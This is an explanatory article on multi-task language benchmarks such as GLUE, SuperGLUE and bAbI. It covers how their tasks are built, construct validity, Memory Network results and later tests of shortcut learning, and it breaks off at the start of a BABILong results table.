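# GLUE, SuperGLUE and bAbI: what multi-task language benchmarks show about model skills

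## What a multi-task language understanding benchmark is

A multi-task language understanding benchmark is a collection of language problems that researchers use to test a computer model's natural language understanding (NLU), the ability to work out what a text means well enough to answer questions or draw conclusions from it. Each kind of problem has its own examples and scoring rule, and the makers usually combine the results into a single number. GLUE, SuperGLUE and bAbI are three well-known benchmarks of this kind. People often cite a score on such a benchmark as evidence of particular skills, such as tracing a pronoun back to the right person. But a score is only a count of right answers, so the skill has to be inferred from it, and several steps in that inference can fail separately.

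### Models, training and test data

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) broadly defines a language model as any model for producing natural language. In practice, the term nearly always means a machine learning system that has learned to predict words in text. Its behaviour depends on numerical settings called parameters, and the largest models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the system's errors.

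Since about 2018, developers have usually trained such systems in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words across a very large body of ordinary text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on labelled examples of a particular task, such as a few thousand pairs of sentences, each marked "paraphrase" or "not a paraphrase". Most people who use a large model today instead prompt it, which means describing the task in the model's input, perhaps with a few worked examples, without changing its parameters. bAbI predates the spread of pretraining, and GLUE and SuperGLUE date from when fine-tuning was the usual approach.

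Researchers who fine-tune a model divide the data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. The researchers compare versions and settings on the development set (also called the validation set), and they leave the test set alone until the end. In *GLUE*, for example, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained each of their models three times and used the test set only for the run with the best average on the development sets. If they had chosen by test results, the winning score would partly have measured luck. They also keep the test answers private for four of GLUE's datasets, so anyone who wants a score has to upload predictions to a website.

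The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that a model gets right. It means little unless you know what guessing would score. GLUE's pronoun task has 146 test examples, and about two thirds of them have the same answer. A program that gives that answer every time scores 65.1%, and none of the models in the GLUE paper did better.

### Four kinds of problem

Four kinds of problem recur in these suites. The paraphrase example below comes from a collection of news sentences and appears in *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018). The other three are shortened from examples in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

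| Problem | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. | Does it follow that Christopher Reeve had an accident? | No |
| Paraphrase | (a) "The procedure is generally performed in the second or third trimester." (b) "The technique is used during the second and, occasionally, third trimester of pregnancy." | Do (a) and (b) mean the same? | Yes |
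| Reading comprehension | A short passage about Barq's, a root beer that the Coca-Cola Company bottles. | Is it a Pepsi product? | No |
| Coreference | Mark told Pete many lies about himself, and Pete put them in his book. He should have been more truthful. | Does "He" refer to Pete? | No |

The first kind is called natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. Christopher Reeve did have an accident, so a system that answers from general knowledge instead of from the premise gets this example wrong. The human annotators accepted the sentences in the paraphrase pair as equivalent, even though only sentence (b) makes the third trimester an occasional case.

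### The three suites and two relatives

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic question-answering tasks developed at Facebook AI Research. The stories come from a small simulated world in which people move about and carry things. For example, a system might read that John is in the playground and has picked up the football, then have to answer where the football is. Weston and colleagues offered the tasks as prerequisites for their long-term goal, a program that could hold a conversation. They took the design from software testing, where a programmer checks one behaviour at a time. Ideally each task is a "leaf" test, as independent of the others as possible, so that researchers can tell from a failure what to repair. Weston and colleagues wrote that a system that fails one task will probably also fail real tasks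 that need the same kind of reasoning, but that a system that solves all 20 is not necessarily close to full reasoning.

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) came three years later from New York University, the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind. It combines nine existing English datasets, which its makers chose over new ones because the field already considered them challenging and interesting. They aimed to "spur development of generalizable NLU systems". They deliberately included tasks with very little training data, expecting a model that learned each task from scratch to do worse than one that used knowledge from elsewhere. GLUE therefore tested transfer between tasks as much as understanding. Bowman (2020), in the talk *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, gave a more practical motive. Machine learning researchers from outside the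 language field had begun trying their methods on language problems, not always significant ones. GLUE, which Bowman helped to build, gave them data, code and a single score to improve.

Two other suites from 2018 had similar aims. One, SentEval, also from Facebook AI Research, tests sentence embeddings. The model under test turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small separate classifier has to solve the task from those lists alone. Conneau and Kiela chose tasks the field already used, and fixed the procedure because small differences in set-up had made published results hard to compare. Relying on embeddings is a disadvantage in tasks with two sentences, because the model has to compress each sentence without first comparing the two word by word. GLUE accepts any system that can produce the answers. Its creators also objected to SentEval's choice of tasks, because many were close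 to sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable) and some were almost solved.

McCann, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce Research introduced the other suite, decaNLP, in *The Natural Language Decathlon* (2018). Its ten tasks include translation, summarization and turning questions into database queries, each posed as a question about a passage, such as "What is the translation from English to German?" A single model has to do all ten, with no parts reserved for any one task, and its ten scores add up to a total between 0 and 1,000. The GLUE paper called this more ambitious but less immediately practical, and GLUE let researchers keep separate components for separate tasks. That judgement suited 2018, when GLUE's looser rules matched the way people worked. In hindsight, decaNLP's format looks much more like prompting, because the task is written out in words as part of the input.

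Largely the same group released SuperGLUE in 2019, with Facebook AI Research as an additional partner. By July of that year, the best GLUE score had passed an estimate of non-expert human performance, which left little room to measure further progress. SuperGLUE has eight tasks, two of them kept from GLUE because they were the hardest, and it adds longer texts and more varied question formats. It was intended as a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" toward general-purpose language understanding technology for English.

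### From a skill to an average

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can resolve pronouns. The researcher turns this skill into a task with a fixed input and output. The input is a sentence with one pronoun and one noun marked, and the output is whether the two refer to the same thing. A dataset supplies the sentences and the right answers, a metric such as accuracy turns the model's answers into a score, and the benchmark averages this score with those from other tasks. SuperGLUE includes a task built this way. Anyone who concludes from the average that a model "understands language" has to reason through all of these steps in reverse, from the average back to the skills.

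Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, spells out the reasoning behind the link from skill to task, which benchmark makers mostly leave unstated. If a competent speaker has every capability that an agent must have to do task T, then a model that does T has reproduced a part of competent language use. But a model may not need the same capabilities as a person, because it can pick up faint statistical patterns across thousands of examples, which people cannot do. Schlangen adds that a claim about skills is worth more the more precisely it could be wrong. For example, "Task T involves the capability to do task T" is uninformative because it is always true.

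A dataset does not properly test a task when its examples do not represent that task. A task has both a description in words and a set of examples meant to represent it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers build and use datasets, follows Schlangen in calling these the task's intensional and extensional definitions. Schlangen gives the example of an image-description dataset in which every image shows a giraffe. Each description may be accurate, but the dataset would test only giraffe description. Similarly, if the statements in a true-or-false task about pictures were true whenever they mentioned giraffes and false otherwise, a model could score perfectly without seeing a picture. The first release of GLUE's question-answering task had a flaw of this sort, which let models solve an easier problem than the intended one, and GLUE's makers had to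 replace that release.

Some examples also have no settled answer. Bowman and Dahl (2021) ask in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". They note that most speakers of US English would say no, but that pedants and regulatory officials have argued that it does.

Scoring a benchmark also involves choices. Weston and colleagues count a bAbI task as passed at 95% accuracy, a threshold they call arbitrary. Their best model scored 95% on reasoning about sizes and 91% on producing lists, so it passed the first task and failed the second, but that difference is not evidence of where competence begins.

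Averaging scores across tasks can hide changes in the individual scores. When McCann and colleagues replaced ten separately trained models with one model for all ten decaNLP tasks, the translation score fell from 25.5 to 13.7, while the score for extracting facts about unfamiliar relations rose from 15.6 to 34.7. In a total, the loss and the gain largely cancel. SuperGLUE weights its tasks equally only for lack of a fair criterion for weighting them differently.

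A fine-tuned model has learned the task from the benchmark's own training set, whereas a person taking an intelligence test already functions without the test. On Schlangen's account, the model's score therefore measures how far a learning method can acquire the capability from that dataset. Prompting is closer to an ordinary exam, but the pretraining text may already contain the test questions, a problem known as contamination.

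The soundness of the whole chain depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe personality traits directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give an example from mathematics in *Measuring what Matters*. The writers of an exam that forbids calculators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do very well on those problems and still make mistakes with larger numbers, so its score would be poor evidence of general mathematical ability, even if every question and mark were correct.

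Bowman and Dahl point out that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully, though evidence that it does can accumulate. As one check, Schlangen proposes collecting a second dataset for the same task in a different way and testing whether a model trained on the first does well on it. If the model does poorly, it has probably learned patterns specific to the first dataset rather than the task itself.

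### One skill at a time, or many together

bAbI and GLUE represent opposite answers to the question of how to make a score interpretable. Weston and colleagues had looked at existing tests built on science exams and children's stories, and found the results hard to read. A single question might call for coreference, deduction and common sense all at once, so a wrong answer did not reveal which of them was missing. Their remedy was to write tasks so simple that each one needs a single skill.

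GLUE's tasks each require a mix of skills. The paper that introduced its largest inference dataset, in a passage that Schlangen quotes, recommends NLI as a benchmark because it involves so many phenomena, such as quantifiers, coreference, tense, belief and ambiguity. A high score on such a task is more impressive than a high score on a bAbI task, since the sentences come from real speech, fiction and government reports, but a low score is harder to act on because it doesn't show which skill is lacking. GLUE therefore includes a separate set of hand-written examples, sorted by linguistic phenomenon, for analysing errors.

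Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to the word "general" in GLUE's name. They argue that if the suite tested a general ability, its makers would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. They see the tasks as a sample of convenience that doesn't explore pragmatics (how context shapes what a speaker means) or treat negation properly. This is a strong objection to reading GLUE's average score as a measure of language understanding, but a weaker one to using the suite as a test of transfer. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show whether a model generalizes across the tasks it includes.

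A planned list of skills might not do better. Bowman and Dahl warn that experts who write their own test examples tend, intentionally or not, to favour the phenomena they already study. Such examples help diagnose particular failures but are a poor guide to overall ability. Schlangen notes that there is no accepted theory of whether, or how, language competence divides into separately learnable parts. bAbI's 20 tasks are one reasonable division among many. The bAbI paper does not present the set as definitive, and it calls for any method that passes the tasks to be tested on real data as well.

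## Writing one test per skill: the bAbI tasks

Weston and colleagues designed the 20 bAbI tasks like software tests, each checking one behaviour as independently of the others as possible. Tests of combined skills could follow later.

The bAbI tasks use artificial stories partly because small artificial problems can make the limits of simple methods obvious. On real text, simple methods such as counting short word sequences tend to work well when there is a very large amount of data, so researchers have little reason to try anything more ambitious.

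Some dependence between tasks was unavoidable. One negation question asks whether Fred is in the office, after a statement that he is no longer there. A system could get this wrong because it can't handle yes/no questions, so a low negation score is weak evidence of trouble with negation unless the system has passed the yes/no task. Weston and colleagues therefore name the yes/no task as a prerequisite for the tasks on negation and relative positions. The task on sizes has two prerequisites, yes/no questions and chains of three facts.

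Weston and colleagues also tried to remove causes of failure unrelated to the skill being tested. Each task's training set should contain all the background knowledge that its test questions need. Answers are single words or short lists, so each is marked right or wrong. The stories contain no errors, and an adult with no training in logic could in principle answer every question correctly. To show what a story looks like to a system with no other knowledge, they shuffled the alphabet, which turned "Where is the football?" into "Mduku ip vdu hbbvfnoo?" The two versions are equally hard for a model that learns only from the task's own examples, but not for a pretrained model, which was trained on text that contains the word "where" many times.

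### How the generator makes a question

The stories come from a simulation that works like an old text adventure game. Each task's world typically has 4 actors, 6 locations and 3 objects, and the vocabulary is about 150 words. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter, 2025) reprints one of the world files, in which John, Mary, Sandra and Daniel move between rooms such as the kitchen and the garden and can pick up an apple, a football or some milk. Each entity has a state, which may include its location, its size or whether it is hungry.

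The simulation then runs a series of commands, such as "joe go playground", "bob go office" and "joe get football". It allows only valid actions, so an actor can't drop something they aren't holding or pick up something another actor has. Actors choose valid actions at random unless a rule directs them, such as one that makes a hungry actor look for food. Each task also restricts the commands, so the simplest task uses only "go", and the task with two supporting facts adds "get" and "drop".

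*bAbI tasks*, the documentation for the public version of the generator, describes how the program keeps a separate record of what a reader could know at each point in the story. If the story has placed John in the kitchen and he then grabs the milk, the program records that the milk is in the kitchen too. It also records which lines of the story established this, so it can list those lines, called the supporting facts, for every question without human annotation.

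A question consists of a question type, a fact and the supporting lines. "Where is John?" and "Is John in the garden?" can share a fact and a supporting line and differ only in type. The program computes the answer from the simulated world, so the answer is correct by construction.

Finally, the program turns commands and questions into English by choosing at random among matching templates. "Get" may become "picked up", "grabbed" or "took", and in the coreference tasks a pronoun can replace a name. The sentences are short, with little nesting, and vary only as much as the templates allow. The public code is a rewrite of the program that produced the original dataset, so it can't reproduce that dataset exactly, but its developers found that results were very similar.

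The generator offers some control over difficulty. In path finding, for instance, a user can set the length of the route and the number of decoy locations. But a fixed script produces each task, and *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) found this too rigid for exploring harder combinations.

### The 20 tasks

Weston and colleagues number the tasks without grouping them. This table sorts them by what they vary.

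| What varies | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts to combine | 1 one supporting fact; 2 two supporting facts; 3 three supporting facts | John, in the playground, picks up the football. Where is it? Playground |
| Who or what stands in which role | 4 two-argument relations; 5 three-argument relations | Mary gave Fred the cake. Who gave it to him? Mary |
| Form of the answer | 6 yes/no questions; 7 counting; 8 lists | How many objects is Daniel holding? Two |
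| Negation and uncertainty | 9 simple negation; 10 indefinite knowledge | John is in the classroom or the playground. Is he in the classroom? Maybe |
| Pronouns and joint subjects | 11 basic coreference; 12 conjunction; 13 compound coreference | Daniel and Sandra go to the office, then "they" go to the garden. Where is Daniel? Garden |
| Time expressions | 14 time reasoning | Julie went to the park in the afternoon and the cinema this evening. Where did she go after the park? Cinema |
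| General rules | 15 basic deduction; 16 basic induction | Lily is a swan and is white. Greg is a swan. What colour is Greg? White |
| Space and size | 17 positional reasoning; 18 size reasoning; 19 path finding | The football fits in the suitcase, and the chocolates are smaller. Will they fit? Yes |
| Motives | 20 agent's motivations | Why did John go to the kitchen? Hungry |

The induction answer doesn't strictly follow, since Greg could be a black swan. Weston and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they can control it in the simulation.

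A story that Spiegelhalter and colleagues print for the task with three supporting facts has five lines.

| Line | Sentence | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandra took the football. | Sandra has the football, somewhere |
| 2 | John took the milk. | John has the milk, somewhere |
| 3 | Daniel moved to the kitchen. | Daniel is in the kitchen |
| 4 | Daniel got the apple. | The apple is with Daniel, so it is in the kitchen |
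| 5 | Daniel moved to the office. | Daniel and the apple are in the office |

The question is where the apple was before the office, and the answer is the kitchen. Daniel goes to the office in line 5, line 4 shows why the apple went with him, and line 3 gives the place they came from. Line 3 contains the answer but mentions neither the apple nor the office, so a program that only looks for sentences sharing a content word with the question will miss it.

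In a story this short, a program could also guess, because the kitchen is the only other place mentioned. Guessing is harder in most of the released stories. Tamari and colleagues report an average of about 52 sentences for this task, against 6 for the task with one supporting fact and about 16 for the task with two. That length makes it harder to tell why a system fails. One that passes task 1 and fails task 3 may be unable to chain three facts, or unable to find them among 50 sentences. Weston and colleagues suggest separating memory from reasoning by moving the supporting facts closer to the question.

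For path finding, another story places the bedroom east of the hallway, the office east of the bedroom and the kitchen east of the office. The bathroom is south of the kitchen. The question asks for the path from the office to the bathroom, and the answer is "east, south", which goes through the kitchen. Only two of the four statements matter. The statement linking the office to the bedroom looks as promising as the one linking it to the kitchen, because both name the starting point, but it leads west to a dead end. A solver has to look ahead, or try one route and come back. Some questions also require reversing a statement. If the den is east of the hallway, the way from the den to the hallway is west.

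### Memory Networks

Most of the systems in the 2015 experiment were versions of one design, which Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) had introduced a few months earlier in *Memory Networks*. They had tested it on a similar simulated world, and the first two bAbI tasks come from that work. So largely the same people developed the model and the test together. They said they wanted a feedback loop in which new tasks would expose weaknesses in models and new models would overcome them.

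A Memory Network stores the sentences of a story in separate slots and learns which ones to retrieve. Suppose that in the story Joe picked up the milk, travelled to the office, left the milk there and went to the bathroom, and the question is where the milk is now. The network compares the question with every stored sentence and picks the best match, "Joe left the milk". It then compares each sentence with both the question and this first fact, and picks "Joe travelled to the office". Finally, it scores every word in its vocabulary against the question and the two facts, and outputs the highest-scoring one, "office".

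Each comparison uses the same kind of score:

s(x, y) = Φx(x)ᵀ Uᵀ U Φy(y)

Here Φx(x) and Φy(y) are lists of numbers that record which words occur in the two texts, but not their order. The network learns a matrix U that converts each list into a much shorter one. The score is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two short lists, so it is high when those lists are similar. Extra features record which sentence came first.

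During training, the network receives the right answer to each question and the supporting facts, which are the sentences it should retrieve. Training adjusts U until those sentences outscore the wrong ones by a set margin. At test time, the network receives only the story and the question. In the hardest setting of the 2014 experiments, a network that retrieved two facts answered 99.9% of questions correctly, while one that retrieved a single fact answered 44.4% correctly.

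### The 2015 results

Weston and colleagues gave each system 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions per task. They described both the number of training questions and the 95% pass mark as arbitrary.

| System | What it learned from | Mean accuracy (%) | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier | Answers | 34 | 0 |
| LSTM | Answers | 49 | 0 |
| Memory Network, original | Answers and supporting facts | 75 | 7 |
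| Structured SVM | Answers, supporting facts and outside language tools | 79 | 11 |
| Memory Network, extended | Answers and supporting facts | 93 | 16 |

The N-gram classifier predicts an answer from short word sequences in sentences that share a word with the question. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the story word by word and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read. The structured SVM (support vector machine), a more traditional classifier, relies on existing programs trained on large amounts of labelled text to resolve pronouns and identify who did what in a sentence.

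The gap between 49 and 93 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of model design, because the Memory Networks were shown which sentences mattered for every training question, while the LSTM had to work this out itself. Weston and colleagues treat the results with supporting facts as an upper limit on what the same kind of model would achieve from answers alone, and concede that such labels are rarely available in practice.

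Two systems with the same mean can also have very different skills. A Memory Network with only one of the extensions, a variable number of retrieved facts, averaged 79%, the same as the SVM. But the SVM scored 99% on yes/no questions and 17% on questions that need three supporting facts, while the Memory Network scored 52% and 100%.

### From a failed task to a cause

Weston and colleagues made three changes to the original network. The first let it keep retrieving facts, and keep adding words to its answer, until it selected a "stop" item. The second replaced single words with sequences of up to three words, which preserve some word order. The third passed the texts through a small neural network before comparing them, which made the score nonlinear. The accuracies below are percentages, and every column after the original includes the first change.

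| Task | Original | Variable number of facts | Plus word sequences | Plus nonlinear score | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three supporting facts | 20 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic induction | 27 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two-argument relations | 71 | 69 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| Basic deduction | 74 | 73 | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| Yes/no questions | 47 | 52 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Indefinite knowledge | 59 | 57 | 54 | 97 | 98 |
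| Size reasoning | 57 | 50 | 74 | 54 | 95 |

Some of these failures were predictable. A network that stops after two facts can't chain three, and one that ignores word order can't tell "the office is north of the bedroom" from its reverse. But the yes/no failure surprised the researchers. The original network scored 100% on "Where is John?" and 47% on yes/no questions, which is about chance. According to Tamari and colleagues' figures, both tasks use the same kind of event, have stories of about six sentences and need one supporting fact. Only the form of the question differs, so the network almost certainly had trouble producing the answer, not finding the fact.

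With hindsight, Weston and colleagues traced the difficulty with yes/no questions to the scoring formula. To answer "yes" or "no", a system has to match the question, the fact and the answer all at once. The original score is linear, so it adds one match between question and answer to another between fact and answer, and neither depends on whether the question and the fact agree.

A small case shows why no amount of training could fix this. Let a(q) be how strongly a question favours "yes" over "no", and b(f) how strongly a fact does. The network says "yes" when a(q) + b(f) is above zero. Take two questions, whether John is in the kitchen (K) and whether he is in the garden (G), and two facts, that he is in the kitchen (k) or in the garden (g). Correct answers require:

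- a(K) + b(k) > 0 and a(G) + b(g) > 0, where question and fact agree
- a(K) + b(g) < 0 and a(G) + b(k) < 0, where they don't

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that a(K) + a(G) + b(k) + b(g) is positive. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same total is negative, so no values of a and b can satisfy both lines. A nonlinear score doesn't have to be a sum of a and b terms, and the network got every yes/no question right once it used one.

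This is the bAbI design at its best, but the task score only narrowed down where the problem was. The explanation came from a formula simple enough to analyse, and repairing the network confirmed it. Researchers would learn much less from the same 47% if they couldn't write down how the model produced its answers.

The result also changes how to interpret the other scores. The original network got 65% on negation, but the nonlinear score raised that to 100% as well, so the network had probably been failing the prerequisite rather than negation itself.

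### The tasks that stayed hard

The extended network still failed four tasks, for at least two different reasons. It scored 85% on counting and 91% on lists, but passed both with more training data, using 10,000 questions for counting and 5,000 for lists. Weston and colleagues suggest that a system could count by adding one each time someone picks up an object and subtracting one each time they drop one. The network has no built-in step for addition, so it has to learn which number word goes with a set of retrieved sentences, and missing a single sentence can change the answer.

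Positional reasoning (65%) and path finding (36%) remained unsolved even with 10,000 training questions. In one positional problem, a triangle is to the right of a blue square and a red square is on top of the blue one. To decide whether the red square is to the left of the triangle, a solver has to reverse the first relation and combine it with the second. Weston and colleagues concluded that both tasks need a general search procedure, which the network lacks. It selects the highest-scoring fact at each step and never revises that choice, so in the path-finding example it could easily start with a wrong step towards the bedroom.

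The evidence for this explanation is better for path finding than for positional reasoning. On path finding, the SVM, which compares whole combinations of facts before choosing, scored 49%, ahead of the extended network. *Dynamic Adaptive Network Intelligence* (Searle and Bingham-Walker, 2015) then reported no errors on the task with a system that stores the rooms as a connected map and looks up a route. On positional reasoning, however, the SVM scored only 61%, so comparing combinations was evidently not enough.

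Weston and colleagues also trained one extended network on all 20 tasks together. Its mean accuracy fell by only a point, to 92%, but it passed 13 tasks instead of 16. Accuracy on two-argument relations dropped from 100% to 80%, a real loss. The network narrowly failed the other two tasks, scoring 94% on induction and 93% on sizes. With 1,000 test questions, chance moves a score near 95% by about 0.7 points either way, so the 94% is almost no evidence that the network had lost the skill.

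### Why the tasks are only prerequisites

Because the tasks are meant as prerequisites, a failure is more informative than a pass. A system that can't link "he" to the last person mentioned isn't a competent reader, but a system that can may still lack almost every other skill. This reasoning depends on all 20 skills being necessary, which Weston and colleagues assume without trying to prove. The assumption is easy to accept for pronouns and negation in sentences this simple, but more doubtful for path finding, since plenty of people converse well and are bad with directions.

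A failed task shows that a particular system, trained in a particular way, did not acquire the skill. The original Memory Network scored 0% on path finding because it could output only one word and the answers need more, a limit unrelated to geography. The counting failure depended on the limit of 1,000 training questions. This suited Weston and colleagues, who wanted to test learning methods and advised against hand-coding solutions, even successful ones, because a hand-coded program wouldn't have learned anything.

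A model can pass a bAbI task without having the skill the task is named for. In the task on motives, the generator always pairs a given motive with the same destination, so tired people go to the bedroom and bored people go to the garden. A model can memorise these pairs without understanding why people do things. The LSTM, which passed no task, scored 91% on this one. Spiegelhalter and colleagues left this task out of their training data because what a model learned from the familiar pairs did not transfer to new ones.

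## Checking that a passed bAbI task reflects the skill

Newer systems soon passed tasks that the 2015 Memory Networks had failed. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, mention two models from 2016 that scored 100% on many of the tasks. Tamari and colleagues later trained several systems on 12 of the tasks together, with 9,000 training examples per task instead of 1,000. The Recurrent Entity Network (2017), which was specialised for bAbI, reached 96.2%, and STM (2020), another specialised design, reached 99.3%. T5, a pretrained general-purpose model, reached 99.5% after the same training.

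These scores come from test stories that use the same names, rooms and sentence templates as the training stories. A system could do well either by tracking people and objects or by learning patterns that work only on stories like these. To tell the two apart, researchers have changed the tasks so that those patterns no longer work.

### Taking away the question or the story

Kaushik and Lipton trained a later kind of Memory Network on each task with the full input, and then with either the story or the question made useless. In the question-only version, they replaced the stories with random ones. In the story-only version, each story kept its answer but came with a random question, so the model had to answer without knowing the original question. The table gives accuracy in percent for nine of the tasks.

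| Task | Full input | Question only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| Two supporting facts | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| Three supporting facts | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| Three-argument relations | 99 | 34 | 31 |
| Yes/no questions | 100 | 50 | 48 |
| Counting | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| Compound coreference | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| Size reasoning | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| Agent's motivations | 100 | 70 | 100 |

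With the story alone, the model scored 50% or more on 14 of the 20 tasks. Not all of these scores point to a shortcut, because some answers are easy to guess. Random guessing gets about half of the yes/no questions right, so the model's 48% on those is unremarkable. Its 85% on counting is more suspicious, because a model given only the question scored 48%. Either model could learn the most common answer, so the extra 37 points must come from something in the stories.

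Removing the question did not lower the model's score on compound coreference. A story from Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggests why. John and Sandra go to the kitchen, and then they go to the bathroom. The answer is "bathroom" whether the question is about John or Sandra, so a program can answer correctly by naming the last place in the story, without working out who "they" are.

The size reasoning task has the opposite flaw. A model can score 91% from the question alone, which is possible only if the same question nearly always has the same answer. If the chocolates fit in the suitcase in one story, they probably fit in the next, so the model can learn the answer and ignore the stories. A pretrained model may not need to learn it from the task, since ordinary text contains plenty of evidence about the sizes of chocolates and suitcases.

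Oddly, on the task with three supporting facts, the model scored 60% without the question and 39% with it. It could have kept its 60% by ignoring the question, so the 39% reflects a failure of training more than the difficulty of the task. Training may also have fallen short when the model saw only half the input, so those scores are minimum estimates, and a better learner might get more out of the stories alone.

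Some datasets do well on this check. On SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), a set of questions people wrote about paragraphs from articles, a stronger model scored 79.1 out of 100 with the full input, 4.0 with only the question and 14.8 with only the passage. Kaushik and Lipton recommend publishing such figures with every reading dataset. Without them, nobody can tell whether a new model is better at matching questions to passages or just better at guessing from the passage.

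A high score on half the input proves that a model could pass without the skill, but not that a particular model did. A network that receives both halves may well use both. Testing that network on stories where the shortcut gives the wrong answer shows whether it relies on the shortcut.

### Mixing skills that the tasks keep apart

Tamari and colleagues rewrote the bAbI generator to produce such stories. In their version, Dyna-bAbI, a configuration file replaces the fixed script behind each task. The user lists the events that may happen (moving, picking up, giving), the language features that may appear (pronouns, negation, "either ... or") and the types of question. The user can also set the story's length and filter for rare cases, such as questions that need many supporting facts.

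One original bAbI task tests tracking objects that people carry and another tests understanding pronouns, but no task tests both. With Dyna-bAbI, a researcher can create a story in which John picks up the milk and "he" then goes to the garden, and ask where the milk is, which requires both skills but no others.

The researchers trained systems on the original data for 2, 7 or 12 tasks, then tested each system on ordinary questions from those tasks and on new stories that combined elements of them. Every element had appeared in training, but many of the combinations had not. Each cell shows percent accuracy on the ordinary questions, then on the mixed ones.

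| System | Pretrained? | 2 tasks | 7 tasks | 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Entity Network | No | 99.0 → 72.0 | 96.8 → 22.2 | 96.2 → 32.0 |
| STM | No | 99.9 → 67.6 | 99.4 → 26.7 | 99.3 → 35.7 |
| BiDAF | No | 100 → 97.2 | 100 → 30.5 | – |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 100 → 98.7 | 100 → 57.7 | – |
| T5 | Yes | 99.9 → 98.1 | 99.8 → 62.7 | 99.5 → 67.4 |

BiDAF and RoBERTa can only copy answers from the story, so they could not attempt the set of 12, which includes yes/no and counting questions. On the simplest mixture, BiDAF, a general question-answering system, did far better than the two networks specialised for bAbI. On the larger mixtures, every system's score fell sharply, though the pretrained systems' scores fell least. The ordinary test questions had not revealed these differences.

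One could object that the mixed test is unfair. Some of its questions depend on knowing that if Mary gives Fred the cake, they must be in the same place. But only two of the original tasks include giving, and neither asks where anyone is, so a network trained only on the stories in those tasks has had no chance to learn the connection. Weston and colleagues wanted each task's training set to contain all the background knowledge its questions need, and the mixed test breaks that rule.

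Tamari and colleagues tested this explanation by adding every possible question about the location of people and objects to the original stories. For the 12 tasks, this raised the number of training questions from 108,000 to about 369,000. T5's accuracy on the mixed stories rose only from 67.4% to 72.2%, so missing information was a small part of the problem.

More varied stories helped much more. The researchers generated about 25,000 new training examples in which questions needing one, two, three or more facts were about equally common, while still holding back some combinations for the test. T5 then reached 84.8%, but its answers were still inconsistent. It could often say where someone was and then fail the same question in yes/no form. On one class of questions about people who were in one of two places, its accuracy was close to zero, which is worse than guessing. T5 had apparently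 learned a rule that reliably gave the wrong answer.

Scores on the mixed stories also correlate more closely with scores on real text. Tamari and colleagues compared how 20 question-answering systems scored on bAbI and on SQuAD. For the original seven tasks, the correlations were between -0.40 and 0.08, so a system's bAbI score was almost useless for predicting its SQuAD score. For the seven-task mixture, the correlation was 0.92. Half of the systems were pretrained and half were not, and this difference may account for much of the higher correlation. Even so, scores on the original tasks did not reflect the difference, which matters a great deal on real text.

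A smaller change can lower scores just as much. In *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, Das, Ko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on the tasks with one and two supporting facts until both scored nearly perfectly. They then renamed the rooms in the test stories, for example changing the office to a library. One model was a Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT), which reads text in segments and carries a memory from each segment to the next. The other was Mamba, which compresses what it has read into a fixed-size state. RMT's score fell to 44.7% on the one-fact task and 0.6% on the two-fact task, while Mamba's fell to 74.4% and 34.5%.

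The models had probably learned to track people and objects only among rooms that appeared in their training data. Training them to output the supporting facts as well, similar to the extra help the 2015 Memory Networks received, did not reliably fix this. It raised Mamba's two-fact score to 45.2%, but it lowered Mamba's one-fact score to 52.7% and made RMT worse on both tasks.

### Hiding the story in a book

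*In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) introduced BABILong, a test that hides bAbI stories in books. The team tested many more models later that year in *BABILong* (2024). A program scatters the bAbI sentences among sentences from a book, keeping both in their original order, until the text reaches a chosen number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. A text of 128,000 tokens has about 89,000 words, the length of a novel.

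In one printed example, Sandra travels to the office, picks up the football there, goes to the garden and then goes to the bathroom. Book text about landscape gardening separates the four sentences that describe these events. The question is where the football was before the bathroom, and the answer is the garden. A model has to find the four sentences, keep them in order and ignore the book's unrelated remarks about gardens.

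The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Kuratov and colleagues counted a model as satisfactory on a task if it answered more than 85% of the questions correctly. They say others should adapt this threshold to their own purposes. The models received instructions and worked examples, but they were not trained on the tasks in the main comparison.

| Supporting facts needed | Without book text | With book text |
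|---|---|---|
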